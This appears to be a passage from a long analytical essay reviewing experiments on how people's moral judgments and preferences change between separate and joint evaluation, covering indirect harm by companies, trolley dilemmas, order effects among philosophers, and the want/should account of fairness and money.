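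In joint rating, people were still more lenient towards the sale when they read nothing about what X knew. The gap between the direct price rise and the ordinary sale was 1.36, almost as large as the 1.60 in separate rating. The gap shrank to 0.15 when people read that X knew, and to 0.16 when X hired Y. Paharia and colleagues conclude that people who can compare cases care about indirectness only as a sign that the company knew less or had less control.

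That is a reasonable reading, though the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the averages. The 1.36 gap had a standard error of about 0.4. If the 0.16 gap had a similar one, the joint ratings are compatible with a true difference of 0.8, which is about what people showed in separate rating. The participants also differed between the two experiments. Those in Kentucky were 44 years old on average and answered online, while those in Cambridge were 28 on average and took part in exchange for a candy bar. Since they were not randomly assigned to an experiment, some of the difference in results may come from who took part and not from how many cases they saw at once.

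People who rate both versions together read in only one that X knew about the price rise, so they may assume that X did not know in the other. People who read only the version without this detail have no such hint. That assumption could explain part of the leniency towards the ordinary sale in the joint ratings of experiment 2B.

### Unexamined motives

Paharia and colleagues suggest that people are lenient towards a company that knows about the harm and controls it because, when they read only about a sale, they don't ask why the company sold. On this account, someone who also reads about a direct price rise sees that X could have raised the price itself, and may start to wonder what it gained by leaving this to Y.

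Experiment 3 tested the idea without showing anyone a second case. It had 142 participants, recruited on or around the Harvard campus. One group read the direct version. Two groups read that X sold the rights knowing the price would rise. They also read a possible motive, that X feared bad press if it raised the price itself, and rated how much this motive had influenced the company. One of these two groups gave the rating before judging how unethical X had been, and the other gave it afterwards.

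The direct price rise scored 6.36. The sale scored 4.40 when people judged it before reading about the motive and 5.42 when they read about the motive first, so considering the motive removed about half of the leniency towards the sale. The two groups did not differ significantly in how influential they thought the motive was (an average of 6.60 for those who read about it first and 5.98 for those who read about it afterwards). People who had judged the sale leniently were nearly as ready as the other group to believe in a bad motive once they read about it. This supports the view that the motive had not occurred to them, or at least had little effect on their judgment.

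The result is only just significant (t = 1.99), so a small error matters more here than in most studies. The paper reports 142 participants, but its degrees of freedom imply 144. A more serious problem is that the researchers told participants about a bad motive for the price rise before asking them to judge the company. Almost any hint of bad faith might make a company look worse, whether it acted directly or indirectly. A group that read about a bad motive for the direct price rise would have shown whether the hint matters more for indirect acts.

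Experiment 3 also leaves a gap in the argument about comparison. It shows that a suggested motive can make people harsher in separate evaluation, but Paharia and colleagues did not ask anyone in joint evaluation what they thought about motives. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people who see two cases think of the motive by themselves. This is plausible, but a direct test would have been easy to include.

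Paharia and colleagues also discuss diffusion of responsibility, the idea that each person involved in a harmful act seems less to blame when others are involved. They suggest that people may think of blame as a fixed quantity, so that any blame given to Y reduces X's share. This would explain why X got some credit for hiring Y even though it controlled everything Y did.

Later evidence counts against the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, asked 90 British participants about a man who instructed another to attack a woman, who died of her injuries. When participants could give each man any score up to 100, they gave the instigator 75.0 for causal responsibility and the attacker 89.9. These scores add up to far more than 100, so participants did not take responsibility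 away from one man to give it to the other. They also considered the instigator less blameworthy and less deserving of punishment than the attacker. In a follow-up with 99 participants, only the difference in causal responsibility was significant, but all three differences appeared when Cheung and colleagues combined the data.

A third study by the same team varied what each man intended. Participants judged the instigator less harshly only when he had not intended the woman's death, whatever the attacker intended. This resembles experiment 2B, in which selling the drug made X look better only when X's foreknowledge was unclear. But participants in the murder study judged two people in one case, while those in experiment 2B judged one company in several cases.

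### Hiring a cleaner

In Experiment 4, 743 participants answered questions about their own behaviour. Each imagined that they could hire a cleaner in a place where the minimum wage was $8 an hour, about what a person needed to live above the poverty level. In the direct version, a domestic worker was willing to clean for $7 an hour. In the indirect version, a firm called Super Cleaners charged $6.50 for every hour a worker cleaned. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept each offer they saw.

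| | Worker hired directly for $7 | Super Cleaners for $6.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | 3.05 | 3.61 |
| Joint rating | 3.92 | 3.44 |

In separate rating, people were somewhat more willing to hire the firm, but the difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = .06). In joint rating, people were more willing to hire the worker directly (p < .04). Paharia and colleagues do not report whether the gap changed between the two conditions, but applying Hsee's test for the music dictionaries to their published figures gives a t of about 2.8. So comparison clearly shifted preferences towards the direct hire, though it is less certain that people preferred the firm in separate rating.

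This is the only experiment in the paper that uses the same scale for unequal harms in both conditions, so it rules out a change of scale as the cause of the shift. It is weaker evidence about moral judgment, because Super Cleaners was 50 cents cheaper and some people may have preferred a firm for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as having someone to complain to. But people who saw both options tended to pass up the saving, which suggests that the worker's pay mattered to them.

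Comparison changed the averages mainly by making people more willing to underpay a worker directly, which Paharia and colleagues do not discuss. Willingness to hire the worker directly rose from 3.05 to 3.92, while willingness to hire Super Cleaners fell only slightly, from 3.61 to 3.44. The direct wage of $7 is below the minimum in either condition, but it may look more acceptable beside an arrangement that leaves the worker with $6.50 at most.

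### More harm and a different question

The reversals in experiments 1A to 1C have two weaknesses. The indirect act always did more harm, and people who saw both cases answered a different question from people who saw only one.

Paharia and colleagues deliberately made the indirect act more harmful, because a reversal requires something to counteract people's leniency towards indirect acts. Suppose this leniency makes people rate the indirect act l points less wrong, and the extra harm makes them rate it h points more wrong. The indirect act looks worse only if h is greater than l, so the order can change in joint evaluation because l shrinks, h grows, or both. They write that indirectness seems less important than harm once people can compare, which is compatible with all three explanations.

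The experiments with equal harm help separate these possibilities. In separate rating, the gap between the direct price rise and the sale was 1.60 when both led to a price of $9, and 1.80 in experiment 1A, where the sale led to a price of $15. The extra $6 a pill apparently did not make the sale look worse, so h was close to zero when people saw one version. In joint rating the leniency was still 1.36, so l had hardly changed. The reversal for the cancer drug thus seems to have come mostly from people giving more weight to the harm in joint rating. This conclusion is tentative because the figures come from different samples, and people in experiment 2B saw four versions while those in 1A saw two.

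If the evaluability explanation is right, people who saw one price rise gave little weight to its size, much as the donors in the study by Caviola and colleagues gave little weight to the number of lives saved. Participants knew that the pill had cost $3, but had no second price rise to help them judge how much worse $15 was than $9. Evaluability can explain this without assuming that people changed their view of companies that act through others. Unexamined motives are needed only to explain why people who rate cases separately are still lenient when X knows about the harm and controls it.

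Paharia and colleagues asked people who saw both cases a comparative question because it seemed the natural way to judge two cases. They point out that this makes their test stricter. With a common scale, they could have tested whether the gap between the cases changed, as Hsee did. Without one, they needed a significant difference in each direction, which they found in all three experiments. Their data therefore show that people order the two acts differently when they score one act than when they say which of two is worse.

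Experiments 1A to 1C do not show that seeing a second case caused the change, because they had no joint-rating group. Asking which case is worse may itself draw attention to the most visible differences, such as $9 versus $15. Some people may also have answered which case turned out worse for patients, although the question was about company X's behaviour. Experiments 2B and 4 did use joint rating, but the versions in 2B did equal harm, and 4 was about hiring, not ethics. For anyone deciding whether to collect single scores or choices, the combined effect of seeing a second case and being asked to choose may be all that matters.

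### Physically indirect harm

Harm can also be indirect without passing through a second company or person. *The Preference for Indirect Harm* (Royzman and Baron, 2002) compares acts that harm someone directly with acts that cause the same harm as a by-product. In one example, a person in the path of a bullet can either pull someone else in front of themselves or jump aside and leave someone else exposed. People tended to consider the direct act more wrong.

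Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, retested two of the original eight scenarios in two preregistered studies, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans. In one scenario, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next donated liver, though the rules forbid this. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper has to stop a parasite from spreading. He can poison the animals in which it reproduces, or poison the parasite with a substance that also kills some of the animals. Five species die out either way.

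Participants saw both acts and said which was more wrong, and by how much. Royzman and Baron had found an average preference for indirect harm of 0.70 standard deviations. Ziano and colleagues found 0.55 for the liver and 0.41 for the zoo among the students, and 0.24 and 0.36 among the Americans. They therefore found the same effect, but smaller, although the comparison is not exact because the original figure covers all eight scenarios. The American averages imply that roughly 55 percent of participants considered the two ways of denying the man a liver equally wrong, while 30 percent thought the direct way worse and 15 percent the indirect way.

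Participants compared acts that did equal harm and still preferred the indirect one. This makes it hard to argue that comparison in general removes the preference. It also fits poorly with experiment 2B, because the official and the zookeeper know what they are doing and control the outcome. People may treat physical by-products differently from harm done through another company, or experiment 2B may have been too small. With 43 participants, a study would miss an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time.

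Some people also defend the distinction between direct and indirect harm on principle. Ziano and colleagues give the example of Catholic hospitals that would not perform an abortion on a woman whose life was in danger, but would perform a hysterectomy, which also ended the pregnancy and left her sterile. Much like the participants who judged the drug sale alone, the hospitals accepted a greater harm because it was indirect, but the hospitals had considered the alternative. Paharia and colleagues call leniency towards indirect agency a bias because it persists when the company has foreknowledge and control, and weakens when people consider motives. They accept, however, that joint evaluation can mislead people too. Their argument is strongest against people who have never thought about why a company acted indirectly, and weaker against someone who has and still believes the distinction matters.

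FORRT's online atlas of replications, *The Preference for Indirect Harm*, lists only one replication of Royzman and Baron, by Ziano and colleagues, and records it as successful. That replication tested physically indirect harm, and no one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2009 experiments on harm through another company. The evidence that judgments about harm through another company reverse therefore rests on the original samples, in which between 21 and 77 people judged each pair of cases side by side.

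## Two moral dilemmas judged at the same time

In the trolley problem, a runaway train is about to kill a group of people, and a bystander can save them only by causing someone else's death. Most people say they would flip a switch to divert the train onto a side track, where it kills one person, but most say they would not push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the train, although that would also kill one person. People usually answer such dilemmas one at a time. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) combined two of them into a single decision to test whether comparison changes people's answers.

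### Two cases and three principles

In the divert case, a train is heading for three workmen. The participant can flip a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill another worker. In the drop case, a train is heading for five workmen, and a very large worker is standing on a trapdoor above the track. The participant can flip a switch that drops him in front of the train, killing him but slowing the train enough for the five to escape. Both acts require only a switch, whereas earlier studies had usually compared diverting with pushing, so they could not separate people's dislike of using a death as a means from their dislike of physical contact.

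Barak-Corren and colleagues consider three principles that people might apply. Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, requires the action with the best outcome, which here means the fewest deaths. The action principle forbids actively causing harm, even to prevent a greater harm. The intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, forbids only intended harm, in particular using a person as a means to an end. It permits foreseen but unintended harm if the outcome is better overall. Dropping the large worker uses his body to stop the train. Diverting the train would work just as well if the worker on the side track were not there.

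| Principle | Drop case alone | Divert case alone | Both at once, with time for one switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Act | Act | Drop |
| Intention principle | Do nothing | Act | Divert |
| Action principle | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

In the joint condition, shown in the last column, the participant stands between two tracks with a train on each and has time to flip only one switch. Dropping the man leaves four people dead in total, diverting the train leaves six, and doing nothing leaves eight. If the divert case had involved the usual five workmen, flipping either switch would have left six people dead, and utilitarianism would not have favoured one over the other.

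### What people chose

In experiment 1, 300 online participants read the drop case, the divert case or both, and answered the question "What would you do?" Experiment 2 repeated this with two new samples of 201 and 309 people, not counting those who failed an attention check. The researchers asked one sample what they would do and the other what they should do, because a person might think it right to drop the man but be unable to go through with it. The table shows the percentage who chose each act.

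| Sample | Drop case alone: drop | Divert case alone: divert | Both: drop | Both: divert | Both: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "would" | 41 | 75 | 45 | 18 | 37 |
| Experiment 2, "would" | 41 | 88 | 43 | 23 | 34 |
| Experiment 2, "should" | 38 | 73 | 46 | 19 | 36 |

When people read only one case, far more were willing to divert the train than to drop the man. When they read both cases, dropping the man was the most popular choice and diverting the train was the least popular. This happened even though diverting was the middle option, with six deaths against four and eight, and people often favour a compromise when they find a choice difficult. Barak-Corren and colleagues conclude that people who face both cases abandon the intention principle and adopt one that treats the cases alike.

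The fall in support for diverting looks more dramatic than it is, because a person who would act in either case can pick only one switch in the joint condition. She will probably save five people instead of three, and then counts as someone who did not divert the train, although she hasn't changed her mind. The joint condition resembles the charity experiment by Caviola and colleagues, in which giving more to one charity could mean giving less to the other.

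The published counts allow a rough correction. Across the three samples, 40 percent of people who read only the drop case would act, as would 77 percent of those who read only the divert case. Presumably, hardly anyone would drop the man but not divert the train. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) found that only 2 percent of participants rated diverting a train as worse than pushing or dropping a man. So if people had brought their separate judgments unchanged to the joint condition, about 40 percent would have acted in both cases, 37 percent only in the divert case, and 23 percent in neither.

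| | Drop | Divert | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changed their mind | 40 | 37 | 23 |
| Observed in the joint condition | 44 | 20 | 36 |

By this estimate, comparing the two dilemmas roughly halved the share of people who followed the intention principle. Most of those who stopped following it chose to do nothing, and only a few chose to drop the man. One person in five still chose to divert the train, so it would be too strong to say that people in general reject the principle once they compare.

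Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that comparison did little to increase utilitarian judgments because each case already states how many people will die and how many will survive, so participants could see the trade-off without a second case. In the charity experiments, by contrast, donors could not tell whether two lives were many or few for the money. They also note that rejecting both of two consumer products usually has no benefit, whereas refusing to kill anyone follows a moral rule.

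### Consistent people and a divided group

A person who would act in both cases and a person who would act in neither are each consistent, in that they give the same answer to similar cases, but they disagree with each other about both. People who would divert the train but not drop the man agree with each of them about one case. Fewer people hold this middle position when they judge the cases together. On the figures above, the chance that two people picked at random hold opposite positions rises from about 18 percent to 32 percent.

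Barak-Corren and colleagues call this polarization. They think it can be useful when it clarifies what people disagree about, and worrying when people need to agree. They present it as a possibility for further research, since they tested only one pair of dilemmas. Nobody in the joint condition could act in both cases, so they infer that people who dropped the man would also have diverted the train. This inference is safe because so few people think diverting is worse. It is harder to know what people meant by doing nothing. Some may have refused on principle to kill anyone, while others may have wanted to avoid a painful choice.

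### When people have to act

In experiment 2, everyone in the joint condition was asked to imagine that their first choice was no longer available, to find out more about those who did nothing. Of the 62 people who had chosen to do nothing, 37 now dropped the man, 20 diverted the train, 4 repeated that they would do nothing, and 1 gave no answer. A split as uneven as 37 to 20 would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100, although neither sample is large enough to be convincing on its own. When these second choices are added to everyone else's first choices, about 65 percent of people preferred to drop the man and about a third preferred to divert the train.

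When people had to cause a death, most chose the act that saved more lives, even though people generally find dropping a man more aversive than diverting a train. Barak-Corren and colleagues had expected that someone committed to the action principle might fall back on the intention principle and do harm in the least intended way. They interpret the result to mean that many people turn to utilitarianism when they have to give up their first principle.

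A simpler explanation does not require anyone to give up a principle. The action principle counts the deaths that a person causes, and each switch causes one, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either switch. Someone who sincerely believes that killing is wrong, but must kill one person, can still prefer to save five people rather than three.

Experiment 3 removed the option of doing nothing from the start. It had 330 participants and used questions from Paharia and colleagues. People who read one case rated how moral it would be for them to flip the switch, from 1 to 10. The average was 6.04 for diverting and 5.00 for dropping (p = .003). People who read both cases said in which one flipping the switch would be more moral, on a scale from −5 (dropping much better) to 5 (diverting much better). Their average answer was −0.45, slightly favouring dropping (p = .035).

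This is a strict judgment reversal, but a small one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.02. As in the drug experiments, the question changed along with the number of cases, and the outcomes were unequal, because dropping the man saved two more lives.

An experiment with equal outcomes and a single scale gave a different result. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, had 336 people, mostly students at Berkeley, rate from 1 to 6 how permissible it was to divert a train or to push a man in front of it. Either act saved five people. In separate rating, diverting scored 4.42 and pushing 2.39. In joint rating, where participants read both cases before rating either, the scores were 4.20 and 2.63. The gap shrank from 2.03 to 1.57 (p < .05), but people still considered diverting much more permissible. Pushing involves physical contact, which may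 have kept the gap wide. Even so, seeing two cases together does not seem enough to make people treat them alike. The reversal in experiment 3 probably depended on the extra lives, the comparative question or both.

Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that organisations that want people to choose the more beneficial act consider leaving inaction out of the options. Doing so also hides a disagreement, since more than a third of the people in the joint condition would rather have flipped neither switch. Similarly, when a rater has to pick the less harmful of two AI answers, her choice does not show whether she would have accepted either one.

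### Principle or pressure

Barak-Corren and colleagues think that fewer people distinguish the cases when they see both because comparison makes people deliberate and look for a principle they can put into words. In earlier research, most people who judged the two kinds of case differently could not justify the difference, and few mentioned anything like the intention principle. Many could state the action principle, however. On this account, people who compare the cases rely on principles they already accept instead of a distinction they can't explain.

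People may instead feel they ought to treat similar cases alike and settle on whichever position allows this, which would make them consistent without a prior principle. The joint condition cannot rule this out. A participant there makes one choice, so she has no earlier answer to match, but she may still prefer an option she could defend if asked about the other case. Barak-Corren and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons or measure their principles in advance.

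People who apply a principle they already hold should give the same pair of answers whichever case they judge first, while people who mainly want to be consistent should adjust their second answer to fit the first. Changing the order of the cases therefore tests which they are doing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate two cases in sequence, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). When diverting the train came first, 46 percent gave diverting and dropping the same rating, compared with 70 percent when dropping came first. For diverting and pushing, 24 percent gave the same rating when diverting came first and 45 percent when pushing did.

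About a quarter of the participants therefore seem to have treated the drop and divert cases alike only because of the order in which they saw them. The order mattered about as much for philosophers as for everyone else. It also mattered at least as much for philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem, though this group was smaller, so the comparison is less precise. This is hard to explain if people simply apply principles they hold.

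However, a wish to match the first answer should affect the ratings of both cases equally, and the ratings did not change equally. The average rating for diverting rose from 3.2 to 4.2, towards "bad", when it came second. The rating for dropping fell only from 4.8 to 4.3, and the rating for pushing from 5.5 to 5.2. People seem to keep their objection to dropping or pushing a man and extend it to diverting the train. The same asymmetry may explain why, in the experiments by Barak-Corren and colleagues, most of the people who left the middle group did nothing instead of dropping the man.

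Lombrozo offers the best evidence that principles matter. Her participants were also asked whether lying, stealing, murder, torture, assassination and forced sterilisation were each never permissible, permissible if the act did more good than harm, or obligatory in that case. She then divided people into a more and a less consequentialist group by how often they let the outcome decide. Seeing the two train cases together narrowed the gap only in the more consequentialist group (p < .05). Whether people answered these six questions before or after the train cases made no difference, which suggests that they were not deliberately matching one set of answers to the other.

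Under a consequentialist principle that saving five lives justifies one death, diverting the train and pushing the man should both be permissible. But when people in the more consequentialist group saw both cases, they rated pushing as more permissible and diverting as less permissible. This looks more like an attempt to bring the two answers closer together than an application of the principle. Order mattered here too, even though everyone had read both cases before answering. Diverting scored 4.59 when it came first and 3.80 when it came after pushing.

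People may also choose general principles to fit the judgments they have just made. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Among those who judged diverting first, 62 percent accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 percent of those who judged pushing first. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the effect again in 2015, when the figures for philosophers were 59 and 62 percent, so the earlier result is weak support for the idea.

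The 2015 study also casts doubt on the claim that deliberation leads people away from the intention principle. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, and 39 percent rated their two cases the same, compared with 54 percent of those without the instructions. Reflection made people more likely to distinguish the cases, but it did not reduce the effect of order.

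Between 51 and 62 percent of each group in that study also said that using one person's death as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The participants were highly educated, and they may have found this principle easier to accept because someone else had put it into words. If Barak-Corren and colleagues' online participants would also have agreed with it, some may have abandoned the distinction between dropping and diverting because they could not state the reason for it, rather than because they thought the reason was bad.

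## Fairness against money: what people want and what they think they should choose

In the train dilemmas, participants decided what to do about strangers. The earliest experiments on joint evaluation were about participants' own money and whether they minded someone else getting more. Max Bazerman, who worked on many of these studies, and several colleagues later described the results as a conflict between what people want to do and what they think they should do. They argue that joint evaluation favours the "should" option, but in the original experiments that option was the one that paid the participant more.

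### Settlements and salaries

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, asked participants to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over a vacant lot between their houses. The two had to divide either the revenue from selling the lot or a tax bill on it. The researchers varied how much the participant would get and whether the neighbour would get the same or more. For example, one settlement gave each of them $500, and another gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800.

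Hsee and colleagues report that 71 percent of participants who rated the settlements one at a time gave the equal one the higher rating, while 75 percent of a different group, who saw the settlements in pairs, said the unequal one was more acceptable. These percentages count individuals, whereas most reversals in this field appear only in group averages. If the two groups were alike, at least 46 percent of people (71 + 75 − 100) would have favored the equal settlement in separate evaluation and the unequal one in joint evaluation.

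The reversal appeared even though the people who gave separate ratings saw several settlements in turn, which should have made their answers more like those of people who saw pairs. However, as in the drug experiments by Paharia and colleagues, the people who saw pairs also answered a different kind of question.

Bazerman and colleagues describe the result as an instability in the weight people give to how others are doing. A simplified formula shows how large the change must be. Suppose that a participant values a settlement at

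value = own payoff − w × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff),

where w is how much she minds each dollar by which the neighbour is ahead. The equal settlement is worth 500 to her and the unequal one 600 − 200w. She prefers the equal settlement if w is greater than 0.5, so most people behaved as if w were above 0.5 when they saw one settlement and below it when they saw two.

The same change could also occur because people care little about the size of their own payoff when they have nothing to compare it with. Even a mild dislike of being behind would then determine their answer. Hsee and colleagues prefer this explanation, which follows from evaluability. A participant can't easily tell whether $600 is a good result, but she sees at once that her neighbour is getting more. The percentages are compatible with either account because they depend only on the relative weight of the two considerations.

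Two years later, Bazerman, Schroth and colleagues (1994) found a similar reversal with job offers. As Paharia and colleagues describe the study, MBA students considered one job that paid $75,000, the same as their classmates made, and another that paid $85,000 when their classmates made $95,000. Students who saw the offers separately were more likely to accept the job with equal pay, while those who saw them together were more likely to accept the one with the higher salary. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, add that the vast majority preferred the higher salary in joint evaluation.

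In the formula above, with salaries in thousands of dollars, the unequal job is worth 85 − 10w and the equal one 75. A student would prefer the equal job only if she minded each dollar of her classmates' lead more than she valued a dollar of her own pay (w > 1). Some students may have felt this strongly. But students also learned something about the market from their classmates' pay. A student who learns that people with the same degree are getting $95,000 may decide that $85,000 is a poor offer, without thinking that anyone has treated her unfairly.

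A study that didn't involve anyone else's pay supports this caution. Hsee and colleagues report that Hsee (1993) described two salaries over four years, one that paid more in total but fell over time and another that paid less but rose. People slightly preferred the larger total in joint evaluation but favoured the rising salary in separate evaluation. This kind of reversal therefore doesn't require a conflict between fairness and money, and can occur whenever the larger sum has an unpleasant feature that people notice without a comparison.

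### The want self and the should self

*Negotiating with Yourself and Losing* (Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni, 1998) attributes such reversals to a conflict within each person between a want self and a should self. The want self follows what a person desires at the moment a decision takes effect, while the should self follows a more deliberate view of what she ought to do, given her long-term interests. On this account, someone who sees only the unequal settlement acts on her annoyance at getting less than her neighbour. When she sees both settlements, she has to weigh that annoyance against $100. *Explaining how preferences change across joint versus separate evaluation* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 1999) reviews the reversals found up to then.

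Milkman and colleagues later gave the two terms a formal definition. Let u₀ be the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from an option immediately, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be what she gets from it in each later period. Option W is a want option relative to option S, and S is a should option relative to W, if and only if

u₀(W) > u₀(S), and

δu₁(W) + δ²u₂(W) + … < δu₁(S) + δ²u₂(S) + …

Here δ is a number slightly below 1, which makes later benefits count a little less than earlier ones. The want option is better now, and the should option is better later. Pizza is a want option relative to salad, because most people enjoy eating it more but would be healthier in the long run if they ate salad.

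A person does better with the should option only if its total later advantage is greater than the immediate advantage of the want option. Milkman and colleagues make this point and give the example of someone who diets when she is already at a healthy weight. They also cite Kivetz and Simonson (2002), who found that 28 percent of people waiting in an airport would choose a $50 bottle of wine as a prize over $55 in cash. Kivetz and Simonson argue that some people commit themselves to a treat in this way because they know they would otherwise indulge too little.

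Milkman and colleagues nevertheless think that people mistakenly choose want options more often than should options. They argue that when a small change of context reverses a preference, one of the two contexts must be causing a mistake, because the best choice usually stays the same. This argument doesn't show which context causes the mistake, so they rely on evidence about self-control, such as low retirement savings and a survey in which 66 percent of people said they gave in to the want self by mistake more often than to the should self. Evidence about people who save too little may not apply to people who turn down an unequal settlement.

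The definition also doesn't predict what happens in joint evaluation. It does predict an effect of delay if we also assume that people multiply all future benefits by an extra factor, β, which is well below 1. Suppose that I is 10, F is 15 and β is 0.5. Someone who chooses for today compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the want option. Someone who chooses in advance compares 5 with 7.5, because both benefits are now in the future, and takes the should option. In the neighbour dispute, nothing suggests that the money arrives later for people who see two settlements, so β cannot explain the reversal. The account needs a separate assumption that a visible trade-off makes people weigh costs and benefits.

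### Who decides which option is "should"

Milkman and colleagues can call the unequal settlement the should option only if they assume that an extra $100 brings lasting benefits, while the displeasure of getting less than the neighbour soon passes. The reverse could be true, since the participant may spend the money within a week and go on living next door to the neighbour for years. The assumption is also doubtful for the job offers, because the better-paid people are other new hires, whom the student might meet every day at work. If her resentment lasts, the higher salary may not be better for her in the long run, in which case it doesn't meet the second part of the definition.

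Milkman and colleagues apply the labels quite freely. They call Hsee's torn music dictionary a should option because the damage causes an unpleasant reaction but the dictionary has more of what a buyer ought to care about. In all their examples of joint evaluation, the option people prefer is also the should option. Unless someone classifies the options beforehand, it is hard to see what result could count against the claim.

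Rogers and Bazerman avoided this problem in a study of delay, which Milkman and colleagues describe. They first asked participants which policies they felt they should support but did not want to, and then selected five, including a higher petrol price to reduce pollution and a limit on fishing to prevent overharvesting. People supported these policies more strongly when they would take effect in the distant future. The same first step would make the claim about joint evaluation testable, because the labels would come from participants who had not yet compared anything.

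Even with better labels, "should" would not necessarily mean moral duty. The definition includes only the chooser's own utility, so a person "should" take the higher salary in the same way that she should go to the gym. Helping other people counts only if it benefits her too, for instance through the pride that Milkman and colleagues expect a voter to feel after supporting a petrol tax.

It is also unclear which settlement a moral person would choose. The unequal one leaves the participant $100 better off and the neighbour $300 better off, so someone who cared equally about both would accept it. Someone who believed strongly in equal treatment might refuse it, but so might someone who was envious. In the settlements Hsee and colleagues describe, the neighbour received either the same as the participant or more. A settlement that gave $800 to the participant and $600 to the neighbour would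 help separate these motives, since an envious person wouldn't object to it. Without such a settlement, we can't tell whether joint evaluation made people less fair, less envious or more interested in money.

Paharia and colleagues write that most people, on reflection, consider salary more important than equal pay. This may well be true of MBA students. But if the evidence for it is that students choose the higher salary when they see both offers, that evidence can't also show that joint evaluation reveals what they think on reflection.

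### When the better-paid option is not one's own

Raters who compare AI answers for harmlessness have no settlement or salary at stake, so the studies in which the "should" option benefits other people are more relevant to them. Milkman and colleagues describe three such studies, all from the early 1990s, which the table compares with the two above.

| Choice | Preferred in separate evaluation | Preferred in joint evaluation | Who gains from the joint preference |
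|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements | $500 each | $600, and $800 for the neighbour | The participant and the neighbour |
| Job offers | $75,000, the same as classmates | $85,000, less than classmates | The participant |
| Charities | Protecting wildlife | Protecting human health | Other people |
| Spending | A consumer product, such as a video recorder | Cleaner air | The public, including the participant |
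| Politicians | A clean record and 1,000 new jobs | A criminal conviction and 5,000 new jobs | Local workers |

Kahneman and Ritov (1994) studied charitable causes such as protecting kangaroos and paying for skin cancer checks for farm workers. Milkman and colleagues call wildlife the want option because it has more immediate emotional appeal, and human health the should option because it matters more by most measures. But both causes help others, so people were choosing between two moral claims. Someone who thought endangered animals deserved priority would say that comparing the causes had led donors away from what they should do. Sunstein and colleagues later found that people offered more for a similar cancer programme after considering dolphins. They explained the change by category normalization, without invoking a want self.

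The air-quality study comes closer to a conflict between conscience and personal desire. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. People favored consumer goods more when they named a price for each improvement than when they said which of the two was worth more. Milkman and colleagues present this as a difference between separate and joint evaluation.

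Irwin and colleagues explain the result partly by the kind of answer people gave. The compatibility effect leads people who answer in dollars to give more weight to things they usually think of in dollars, such as a video recorder. The prominence effect leads people who choose to give more weight to whatever they consider most important. Both effects could occur even if people saw the same number of improvements when choosing as when answering in dollars. The study is therefore stronger evidence that choosing brings out public-spirited preferences than that comparing improvements brings them out.

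The politicians are the hardest case for a moral reading of "should". Lowenthal (1993) described two candidates for Congress. One had a clean record and would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other had a misdemeanour conviction and would bring 5,000. People rated the candidate with the clean record more favourably in separate evaluation but voted for the other in joint evaluation. Milkman and colleagues call the convicted candidate the should option. A voter who thinks mainly of the unemployed would agree, but one who thinks that public office requires integrity would say they should choose the candidate with the clean record.

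According to Milkman and colleagues, the separate ratings in Lowenthal's study measured how likeable each candidate was. Participants may therefore not have changed their minds, since a person can like an honest candidate and still vote for a less honest one who will create more jobs.

The earlier experiments on overhead costs and on hiring a cleaner fit the claim better, because people who could compare the options favoured the charity that saved more lives and tended to pass up the cheaper cleaning firm. The cleaner study comes closest to testing a should option that costs the chooser money and helps someone else, though hiring the cleaner directly still meant paying less than the minimum wage.

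People who can compare options often move towards the one with the larger or more important benefit, whether that benefit is a salary, jobs for other people or lives. This pattern can look selfish in one study and conscientious in another, but it is not a general preference for duty. The train dilemmas are one exception, because comparison mainly led people to do nothing, although that left the most people dead.

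### Emotion and reason

The want/should distinction later became part of a broader claim about emotion. In *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality*, Bazerman, Gino and colleagues (2011) argued that moral problems often provoke emotional responses, which can lead to ethical failures that more deliberate, analytical thinking would prevent. They recommended joint evaluation to encourage such thinking, writing that people who consider one option at a time are more likely to base moral judgments on emotions than people who compare several. Bazerman repeated the claim in a 2015 talk, *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions*.

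Kaplan (2014) objected that this explanation sets up a false division between an emotional self and a cognitive one. According to *Reply* (Shu, Bazerman and colleagues, 2013), which appeared online before the printed exchange, Kaplan argued that people are conscious of feeling and thinking at the same time, that emotion plays a part in joint decisions, and that cognition plays a part in separate ones.

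The neighbour dispute illustrates the last two points. A person who sees only the unequal settlement has to notice that $800 is more than $600 before she can resent the settlement, so her supposedly emotional response begins with a calculation. A person who sees both settlements may feel greedy, or fear that she will regret turning down $100. Similarly, donors choosing between wildlife and human health are acting on a feeling when they feel obliged to put people first.

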